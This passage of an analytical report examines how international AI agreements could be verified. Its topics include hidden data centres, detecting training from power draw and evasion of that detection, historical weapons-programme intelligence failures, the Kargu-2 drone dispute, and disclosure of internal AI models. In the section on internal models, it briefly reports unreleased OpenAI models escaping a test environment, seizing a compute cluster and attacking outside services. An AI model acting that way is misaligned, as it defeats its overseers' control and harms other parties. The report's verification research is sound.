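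Safety advocates, by contrast, worry that the checks would be too weak. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that they criticised an earlier bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Under that bill, evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Without a licence requirement or some other test of independence, a company might choose lenient evaluators.

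Even a good evaluator would see only what the company can see, which in Anthropic's case excludes the US military's use of Claude. China would also have little reason to trust evaluators whom Washington had approved. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could ease the trade-off between states, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that no spies had infiltrated it, conditions that the inspections in Iraq did not meet.

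### What joint trials would have to show

Daley wants government agencies, laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists to test monitoring systems before governments settle their negotiating positions. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring system. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so Daley proposes short cycles of testing and revision.

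A useful trial would need a skilled team trying to cheat. If the team hid 20 forbidden training runs among many permitted ones and the monitors caught all 20, the true detection probability could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The monitors would also have to raise few false alarms, since each one would lead to a demand for more access.

The alarm would also have to come within days, because a training run like DeepSeek-V3's can finish in under two weeks with enough chips.

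A second team should try to work out the laboratory's secret methods and plans, using everything the monitoring system produced, satellite pictures, job advertisements and the best available AI. A third team would attempt the same without the monitoring data. The difference between their results would show how much the system leaked. The trial should last long enough for small leaks to accumulate.

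Sceptics claim that the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets makes agreement impossible. They would have a strong case if every system that detected the cheating in a trial also revealed important secrets. If one system detected nearly all of it and revealed very little, their claim would look much weaker, at least for data centres. Governments should agree on the standard for passing before the trial, so that opponents cannot raise it afterwards.

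Even a successful trial could not make a government want an agreement. Gallagher's history of the test ban ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete ban was not an American priority, even if it could be verified satisfactorily.

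## How large an AI programme could stay hidden

Even if two governments agreed on how to inspect each other's declared computers, each would still worry about computers the other had not declared. An *undeclared facility* is a site that its owner has not reported to the body entitled to know about it. Hardly anyone thinks a country could hide a site as large as Colossus 2, the largest in Epoch AI's database, or that inspectors could find every rack of chips in a country the size of China. Recent estimates of how much computing power could stay hidden range from 10,000 to nearly three million H100-equivalents.

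### Why ten megawatts matters

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size at which each method of enforcing an AI agreement stops working. It concludes that tracking new chips from the factory, or watching chips in known buildings, works almost as well for small sites as for large ones, because monitors follow each chip. Chips already in unknown buildings are much harder to find when the buildings are smaller.

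| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Would it stand out if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, in great numbers | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No |

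Analysts recognise open sites mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it gives off 10 MW of heat. Equipment that can remove this much heat is economical only above 5 to 10 MW, so it is usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

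The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so that 3% of the smaller ones still amounts to well over 150,000 buildings with a cooling tower. Most presumably don't have a whole row of towers, but an analyst would need a good picture to tell the difference.

A steady load of 10 MW is obvious to the power company, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too, so the load alone doesn't identify an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A foreign monitor would also need the power company's cooperation to see its electricity records.

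The threshold depends on heat, so the equivalent amount of computing depends on the chips. At Horinger, Huawei's chips use about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, so 10 MW would supply fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2, the same power supplies nearly 12,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continues for five years, a 10 MW site will hold about ten times as much computing as one does today.

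### The test behind the threshold

The evidence that satellites can find data centres above 10 MW but not smaller ones comes from a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer released a program that picks out data centres in satellite pictures. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that could find half of such sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true threshold could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the test sets no lower limit, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

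If a program searched a million buildings and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand, inspectors would still have 1,000 false alarms to rule out (these figures are invented).

### When the owner is trying to hide

The 10 MW threshold assumes that the owner has not tried to conceal the site. If the owner has tried, Koopmanschap and Barten say, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They also say that deliberate concealment has been studied too little, so this range rests on judgement rather than measurement.

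Koopmanschap and Barten estimate a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster by counting chips. Using Epoch AI's data, they trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million belong to unidentified owners in China, and 3.4 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for and limit any hidden cluster to that size.

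This upper limit could be too low, because a government could secretly use chips that belong, on paper, to a well-known company. The limit would hold only if inspectors also checked that the traced chips were where their owners said.

Whether a hidden site of a given size matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that set strict limits, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, on the total calculations in a training run. The next table assumes that an H100 can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and that 40% of that capacity goes to useful work.

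| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 10 months | Almost 800 years |

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the strictest limit in a month, and satellites would probably never detect it. Negotiators who choose a low limit therefore rely on informants and chip records to enforce it. If they choose the loosest limit, a site small enough to escape satellite detection could not finish a forbidden run in any useful time.

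Some forbidden work needs hardly any chips. A member of MIRI's technical governance team cites early findings that researchers developed and tested about two-thirds of recent improvements in AI methods with less computing power than 16 H100s supply. A search for buildings would not find a project that small, though its researchers might need a much larger cluster to confirm that their ideas worked.

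### How much could escape a treaty

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation to governments rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to locate the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect.

A supplement on covert projects estimates an 80% chance that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. With less capable monitors, the figure would be higher. The estimate counts a diversion as successful even if it leaves plenty of ambiguous evidence.

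Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that 98.5% of existing chips are traceable and 1.5% could be hidden. The 1.5% figure is slightly above the top of the supplement's range, so it is closer to a bad case than to a central estimate. The post is not an independent check on the scenario, because its author wrote part of it.

A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the monitoring in MIRI's proposed treaty, but says that "nobody knows". The number should fall as hidden chips wear out, provided their owner cannot replace them.

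The estimates look similar when applied to the same stock of chips. If the world has 20.2 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% to 1.4% is about 20,000 to 280,000, which is within MIRI's range and overlaps Koopmanschap and Barten's. But the AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the same percentages would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario follows a covert project with about 500,000.

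This agreement is weak support, because nobody has tested any of the estimates against a real attempt to hide chips. The estimates also measure different things. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the size of one site, while the other two cover everything a cheat could keep, across any number of buildings.

Chip smuggling offers a rough real-world comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the 1.4% at the top of the AI Futures Project's range. However, export controls are much weaker than the proposed treaty, since nobody had to account for a chip after its sale. Many smuggled chips may also be running in ordinary commercial data centres that satellites can see. The smuggling estimate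 suggests that 1.4% would be too low for a badly enforced treaty, but it is weak evidence about a well-enforced one.

### Secret training at a declared site

A state or firm might not need a secret site if it could do forbidden work at one it had declared. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a tamper-evident power meter could reveal a large training run at a site that was supposed to be serving customers.

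When many chips train one model, they calculate, exchange results, then calculate again. The cycle takes about a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with it. Chips that answer customers' questions have no common rhythm. The training rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. In simulations, a test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

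Kimpson and colleagues' method detected 96% to 100% of training runs from five minutes of data when the operator was not trying to hide them and the meter took at least two readings a second. The false alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute period. A day contains 288 of these periods, so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. To avoid this, the researchers also combined the evidence from successive periods into one verdict, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for the whole run.

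They then simulated eight kinds of evasion. Most barely affected the detector. The most effective hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In a small experiment with real training, an operator using this evasion needed 93% more computing to get an equally good model. Another version needed 267% more, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours.

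Of the 200 simulated runs that used the most effective evasion, 26 were still undetected after the first day. For nearly all of these, the evidence was not building up, so the same meter could have monitored them for a year without raising the alarm.

These results are promising but come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but had to construct their own model of how a site draws power when it serves customers. They measured the overhead of evasion on a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method detects a rhythm in power use, so some legitimate work with a similar rhythm could trigger it. Sensors much closer to the chips have worked on real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues cite one study that separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, and another in which accuracy fell from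 98% to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2025 that monitors could identify computing work from its power use if a well-resourced state disguised it. The new study weakens that objection for large training runs by suggesting that disguising them may nearly double the cost. But monitors can only install meters in buildings they know about, so good meters at declared sites would give a cheat more reason to build an undeclared one.

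### What finding nothing shows

Suppose that analysts search a country for a secret AI programme and find nothing. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was a programme. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

Probability after silence = prior × (1 − d) ÷ [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior) × (1 − f)]

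The prior is the probability before the search, d is the detection probability, and f is the false alarm rate. Silence means the search raised no alarm of either kind.

In this example, analysts initially put the probability of a hidden programme at 20%, and a search with a 5% false alarm rate finds nothing. If the search had a 60% chance of detecting a programme, the probability falls to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.76), or about 10%. If it had only a 10% chance, the probability falls to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.76), or about 19%, so the search provides almost no evidence, even if it took a year and was very expensive.

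An alarm from the weak search would also provide little evidence. It would raise the probability from 20% to 33%, whereas an alarm from the better search would raise it to 75%.

Repeating a weak search helps only if each attempt has an independent chance of success. Five independent searches, each with a 10% detection probability, would lower the 20% to about 16% if none raised an alarm. But if the site looks like a warehouse from above, a fifth satellite picture will probably miss it for the same reason the first did, and an interview with a former employee would add more information.

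A search that finds nothing also changes which kind of programme is likely. Suppose the 20% prior consists of a 10% chance of a large programme, which the search would detect 90% of the time, and a 10% chance of a small one, which it would detect 10% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a large programme falls to about 1%, while the chance of a small one stays at 10%. A useful report would give a separate probability for each size of programme, because reporting only that "no programme was found" hides this difference.

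The detection rate for hidden sites, d, is the hardest number to estimate, because the rate for open sites is a poor guide to it. The best evidence about determined concealment comes from older weapons programmes whose full extent eventually became known.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of that work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed medicines and vaccines. According to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the effort employed tens of thousands of people.

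The West had an early warning in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The dispute lasted until 1994, when Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

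Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then the programme had been violating the treaty for more than a decade. American officials had suspected a violation but badly underestimated its size.

The case also shows how much the chance of a leak depends on the country. If 20,000 people worked on the programme for 15 years and only one exposed it, each had about a one in 300,000 chance of doing so in any year. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 0.3% chance of exposure in a year, far below the 63% in the earlier example. One defection is a very small sample, and the Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave. Still, treaty monitors should not assume that a large staff guarantees an informant.

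### Iraq, missed and then imagined

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and accounted for all of it. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same complex. It was enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive it.

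The *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993) records that the attackers' target list had two Iraqi nuclear sites when the bombing began, and that inspectors found more than twenty after the war. Because Iraq lost and had to let inspectors in, this is one of the few cases in which outsiders could compare what they had known with what was there.

In 2002 American intelligence made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors returned that November and carried out hundreds of inspections. In March 2003 the head of the nuclear inspectors, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. A presidential commission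 concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements.

The first error helped cause the second. Analysts who remembered 1991 knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors before, so they tended to explain missing evidence as successful deception. In terms of Bayes' rule, they treated d as close to zero, which made the absence of evidence uninformative. But the inspectors of 2002 could go to undeclared sites, including some that American intelligence had suggested. They were much more likely to find a large programme than the inspectors who had checked only declared material at Tuwaitha, so their failure to find one should have counted for more.

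### A record with errors in both directions

Montgomery and Mount (2014), in *Misestimation*, reviewed American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes and found that the United States had overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. In one of the earliest estimates, from mid-1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in 1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949.

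The errors went in both directions, so analysts of hidden AI need a wider range. Raising or lowering every estimate would work only if the errors had all gone one way. Someone who has just missed a programme will be tempted to shift the whole range upwards rather than widen it, as the Iraq analysts did.

The historical record, like the list of leaked uses of AI, omits whatever nobody found. If states ran 20 secret programmes and outsiders eventually discovered 12, a historian would know of only those 12 and might conclude that secrecy always fails. The missing eight would probably be smaller and better hidden, so the record would also exaggerate how large secret programmes tend to be.

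Cases that came to light for reasons other than foreign detection are a partial remedy. Iraq's weapons programme was exposed after it lost a war, and in 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Researchers can estimate how much foreign governments were missing by comparing what they knew just before the disclosure with what was disclosed. However, such cases are few, and governments that lose wars or give up their weapons may not be typical of those that hide them.

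The record of false alarms is also incomplete. It took an invasion to prove that Iraq had no stockpiles. Without one, a false suspicion can last for decades and may never be counted as a mistake.

### What would narrow the range

A better test of satellite detection would be cheap. Researchers could mix pictures of several hundred known data centres between 0.5 and 50 MW with pictures of hospitals, factories and warehouses, then ask analysts who had not seen them before to pick out the data centres. With 100 sites in each size group, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The test would also give a false alarm rate for each size. A second round could use sites that a separate team had chosen as especially hard to recognise, and its details could stay unpublished.

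The power meter method needs a trial at a working data centre. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record real training on many chips with an external meter, but they do not yet have the equipment. Measurements of ordinary customer traffic would be just as valuable, since customer traffic is the weaker half of their simulation.

Monitors could rule out some proposed hiding places if they proved infeasible or easy to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether anyone could build undersea sites large enough to train leading models, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

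Random inspections would help much more with large sites than with small ones. Inspectors who visited 1,000 data centres would have a 75% chance of reaching any particular site above 10 MW if there were 1,325 of them, the highest estimate. The chance would be 3% for a site above 0.1 MW, since there may be 30,000 of those. Both figures assume that the site is on the list inspectors choose from, and a secret site might not be.

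Inspectors therefore need leads from other sources. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including a group aimed at covert projects. Baker and colleagues suggest using the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. They also suggest comparing AI data centres with their declared designs, as nuclear inspectors do with the buildings they inspect, which could reveal a hidden room of undeclared computers. These checks should complement satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still have an odd purchasing history or floor plan.

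A more complete count of chips would lower the estimate of how large a hidden programme could be, whatever kind of site it used. Koopmanschap and Barten could not match 4.5 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Each one that investigators traced and saw in place would be one fewer available to a secret programme. Tracing chips will get harder as the stock grows. If the AI Futures Project's scenario is right about 2029, investigators who wait until then will have about ten times as many to trace.

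## Whether having a system shows that it is used

Investigators who traced every chip in a country would know how much computing the country could do, but not what the chips were used for. The police in Tampa left an expensive system idle for months, so analysts who rely on physical evidence can't be sure that a system is used just because someone paid a lot for it.

How much possession proves depends on how many organisations would have the system even if they never used it. If nobody can use a system without having access to it, Bayes' rule simplifies to:

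Odds of use after finding the system = odds before ÷ share of non-users that also have it

In a hypothetical example, analysts put the chance that an organisation uses a system for a particular purpose at 20%. If only 5% of organisations that don't use it for that purpose have the system, finding it raises the chance to 83%. If 80% of them have it, the chance rises only to 24%. Possession is therefore strong evidence of use for single-purpose equipment, but weak evidence of a particular use for chips, chatbots and other things that people buy for many reasons. Inferring non-use from lack of access is much safer, because an organisation cannot have used a system it had no access to.

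### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The hardest military question is whether a person or a machine chose a target. The best-known dispute concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone made by STM that dives into its target and explodes. In 2020, Turkey was helping the government in Tripoli fight the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo, reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It described the weapons involved as unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

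News reports soon drew dramatic conclusions from these lines. The Independent's headline was *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, more cautiously called the incident "a possible use" of autonomous weapons.

The panel's wording supports the cautious reading. The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone hit any particular convoy. "Programmed" describes how someone had set up the weapon, not what it did in an attack. Even an attack without a data link would not prove that the machine chose the target, because an operator could pick out a vehicle on a screen and let the drone follow it without further contact. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone could search for targets on its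 own, but KPBS (2021) notes that people can operate the Kargu-2 manually or autonomously.

Later accounts also added details that the panel had not established. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) dates the drone's likely use to March 2020, but the panel dated only the announcement of the offensive, on 27 March, not the attacks that followed. An analysis from The Verge, reprinted in the Red Cross (ICRC) teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says the panel reported that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but the panel used that phrase about their Pantsir air defence systems. The analysis correctly notes that the panel never said outright that the drones had killed anyone.

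STM's statements don't settle the matter. The Independent quotes STM as saying that the drone uses machine learning to "select and engage targets". After the UN report, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both statements could be true if the software proposes a target and a person has to approve it. But STM also had a reason to impress buyers with the first and calm critics with the second.

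### What could have settled it

The claim that a machine chose to kill someone in Libya combines several smaller claims, and the published evidence gets weaker at each step.

| Claim | What the panel published | What could have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| The Kargu-2 reached Libya | An entry in a list of arms transfers, dated 27 May 2020, and a one-page infographic | Wreckage with a serial number, or shipping papers |
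| Fighters used it against Haftar's troops | A sentence naming it alongside other drones | Dated video, or fragments from the site of an attack |
| It attacked without a data link | A sentence about its programming | Settings stored in the drone, the control station's log or recordings of radio traffic |
| Software chose the target | Nothing specific | Camera images and a log showing who or what selected the target, and when |
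| The attack killed someone | Nothing explicit | Medical records matched to fragments of the drone |

The panel gives one footnote for its whole account of how the fighting changed, so readers cannot tell which sources support the sentence about programming. Those listed include confidential military sources, UN reporting, two published analyses and social media commentary.

The panel could be far more thorough when it investigated deliveries. To show that the cargo ship *Bana* had carried Turkish weapons to Tripoli, it obtained written testimony from three crew members, photographs of howitzers on board and a receipt for fuel bought in the port. Delivering a weapon broke the embargo whether or not anyone fired it, so the panel had little reason to establish how the Kargu-2 chose its targets. Turkey also did not answer the panel's questions about arms supplies in any detail.

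Investigators might have been able to answer most of the technical questions by examining an intact Kargu-2 that had failed to explode, if its memory was readable. The control station would have been better evidence because it survives a successful attack, but it stays with the people who launched the drone. Satellite images would have helped little. After explosions killed 17 civilians south of Tripoli in June 2020, the panel's satellite images were too coarse to identify even the type of weapon.

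### What Trump and Xi agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi reached an understanding in November 2026 about human involvement in military decisions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from one television interview. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

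These versions would apply differently to a Kargu-2. The first would require a person to be involved in each attack. The last would allow a general to approve an offensive in the morning and leave the drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day.

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that the US-China understanding on human control of military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. For now, the understanding is evidence of what the two governments want to be seen supporting, and no known evidence could show that either had broken it.

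Even the strictest version depends on what "involved" means. One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender spent about 20 seconds on each target, so a human was involved every time, but only briefly.

### What the Geneva talks could still decide

A day after Bessent's interview, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from countries including the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the text, which leaves open whether any rules will be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed forces have already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts. If UN-mandated investigators could not establish such use in Libya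 in a year, a new treaty would need better evidence than they had.

Drafters can make a rule on autonomous weapons easier or harder to verify. A ban on weapons that can attack without a person's approval would restrict capability, which inspectors could check in peacetime by examining the weapon. A requirement that people exercise proper judgement would be closer to what most campaigners want, but to check it, inspectors would have to find out what operators were thinking. The talks take place under a convention that works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it could block either rule.

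### What logs, inspections and exercises can show

A good log would record when a drone took off, whether it had a data link, which target the software proposed and when someone approved it. Such a log would have resolved much of the Kargu-2 dispute. But the armed force that owns the weapon also keeps the log. The cryptographic commitments that Harack and colleagues propose for data centres could stop that force from altering an entry later, but not from making a false one.

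An accurate log can record that someone pressed a button without establishing that they exercised any control. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and operators reject ten. Even if all ten rejections were correct, the operators stopped only a tenth of the mistakes. The log would list the ten rejections, but someone would have to investigate the targets separately to find the 100 mistakes.

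Exercises can measure this more directly, because the organisers know the right answers. They could plant 50 false targets among real ones and count how many the operators reject. They could also jam the data link and see whether the drone returns, circles or attacks. However, operators who know they are being watched will probably take more care than they would in combat, so good results show what they are capable of but may overstate how well they usually perform.

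Inspections are most useful for ruling out uses. If a drone's hardware prevents it from attacking without a signal from its operator, nobody has used it to attack without one. If only software prevents such attacks, an update could remove the restriction the day after the inspectors leave. If the drone can already attack with or without an operator's signal, as the Kargu-2 reportedly can, inspecting it cannot show which mode its owner used.

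### Models that laboratories use but do not sell

An observer who looks only at the models an AI company sells will underestimate both what the company has and what it uses, whereas one who assumes that an army uses everything it owns will overestimate use. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A report on automated AI research by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes the incident. OpenAI's customers could not have known from its product list that these models existed or were running.

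Outsiders have four main ways to estimate what they are missing. One is to measure the time between when a model is first known to exist and when it is publicly released. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, and announced a model of the same class for general use on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). Dating this level of capability from the public launch would therefore be at least nine weeks late. The true gap was longer, because testers had already evaluated an earlier version.

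Outsiders can use the time gap between a company's internal and public models to roughly estimate the gap in capability. IFP cites data in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If the internal models are three months ahead and follow the same trend, they can handle tasks about 35% longer. Outsiders would most want to know the capability gap when a single model jumps well ahead of the trend, but this estimate fails in that case.

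Computing purchases give a looser limit. In principle, an analyst could estimate a company's total computing power, subtract what it needs to serve customers and treat the rest as available for internal work. But subtraction magnifies the relative error. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, give or take 20%, and uses 600,000 to serve customers, give or take 30% (invented figures). The remainder is 400,000, but if the two errors are independent, it could range from about 130,000 to 670,000. The remainder would also include idle chips and chips used to train models that the company plans to sell.

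Statements by staff can show what the computing is for. In the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI development, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by IFP's count, supported a request based on the claim that their employers were close to fully automating AI research. Their support is stronger evidence than a similar claim from outsiders, because many of the signatories could see the internal models at work. But IFP notes that the letter gave no specific justification, so it cannot show how much research the models do. Anthropic has published more specific findings on how well its models handle open-ended tasks from its technical staff. It chose which findings to publish, though, and a company that wants investors to believe in rapid progress has a reason to choose impressive ones.

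The last source is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and test results. System cards often contain facts that nobody outside the company could measure. But they usually appear when a model is released, so they reveal little about the models a company is using now and nothing about those it never announces.

### An outside assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

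Restricted models are a middle case, because the public knows they exist but cannot try them. Anthropic said it had restricted Mythos Preview because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to organisations that would use it to secure their software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Some people suspected that this was marketing. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was boasting about a powerful model that others could not evaluate.

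Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the company's claim using only public evidence. Epoch AI separated finding flaws in software from writing code that exploits them. To measure the second skill, it combined about 15 sets of hacking tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

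Some testers saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version. Some of the tests were also too easy to show differences between the best models.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. If older models would have found as many flaws per dollar, spending 3.6 times as much on them would have produced the same increase. Epoch AI therefore looked for a case in which people had already searched hard with other AI tools. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.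 Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

Direct access helped but left some doubt. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested the model itself, reported "significant improvement" on simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In later tests, Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated attacks in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index because the institute had not published the model's average score.

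The assessment was possible because Anthropic announced the model and let others test it. The assessment measured capability well, and partners such as Mozilla and Amazon's cloud division reported using the model to check their own code. None of this showed what Anthropic's own staff were doing with the model.

### Proposals for disclosing automated research

Outsiders would not need such indirect methods if companies published figures on their internal use. IFP proposes five categories of information: general AI capabilities, capabilities relevant to AI research, what each company has automated, how it manages the risks, and the rules its models are meant to follow.

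The third category would best distinguish having a model from using it. One of its measures, the difference in test scores between internal and public models, shows only what a company has. But it also includes measures of use: how the company divides its computing between research and customers, how much of that computing goes to experiments that AI designed, and how often people review the work they give to AI. These would distinguish a company whose internal model is far ahead of its public one but designs few experiments from a company that has handed most of its research over to AI.

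IFP wants companies to publish these figures voluntarily. It argues that rival laboratories probably already know the general technical facts, and that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs commercial secrecy. It recommends legal duties only for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the rules that models follow. One bill it discusses, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to send the US government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

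Voluntary figures would be better than none, but they would probably flatter the companies. A developer could publish the share of its code that AI writes and leave out how often anyone checks it. Companies might also count differently. For example, only some might count a researcher's glance at a result as a review. IFP separately recommends placing staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, inside the leading companies. The published figures would be much more useful if these staff could compare them with internal logs.

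### From stated intent to confirmed use

Analysts can avoid many of these errors by grading the evidence for each claim.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stated intent | A plan, speech or forecast | Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic predict full automation of AI research by 2028 |
| 2. Attempt to acquire | A tender or an order | A Chinese military laboratory requests 16 Nvidia H100s |
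| 3. Possession | A delivery record or a sighting | The UN panel lists the Kargu-2 among arms transfers to Libya |
| 4. Tested capability | Results from a trial | AISI tests Mythos Preview on simulated attacks |
| 5. Fielding | Access for the people meant to use it | Claude is available on the US military's classified systems |
| 6. Reported use | Accounts from witnesses or unnamed sources | Two sources say US forces used Claude in the Maduro raid |
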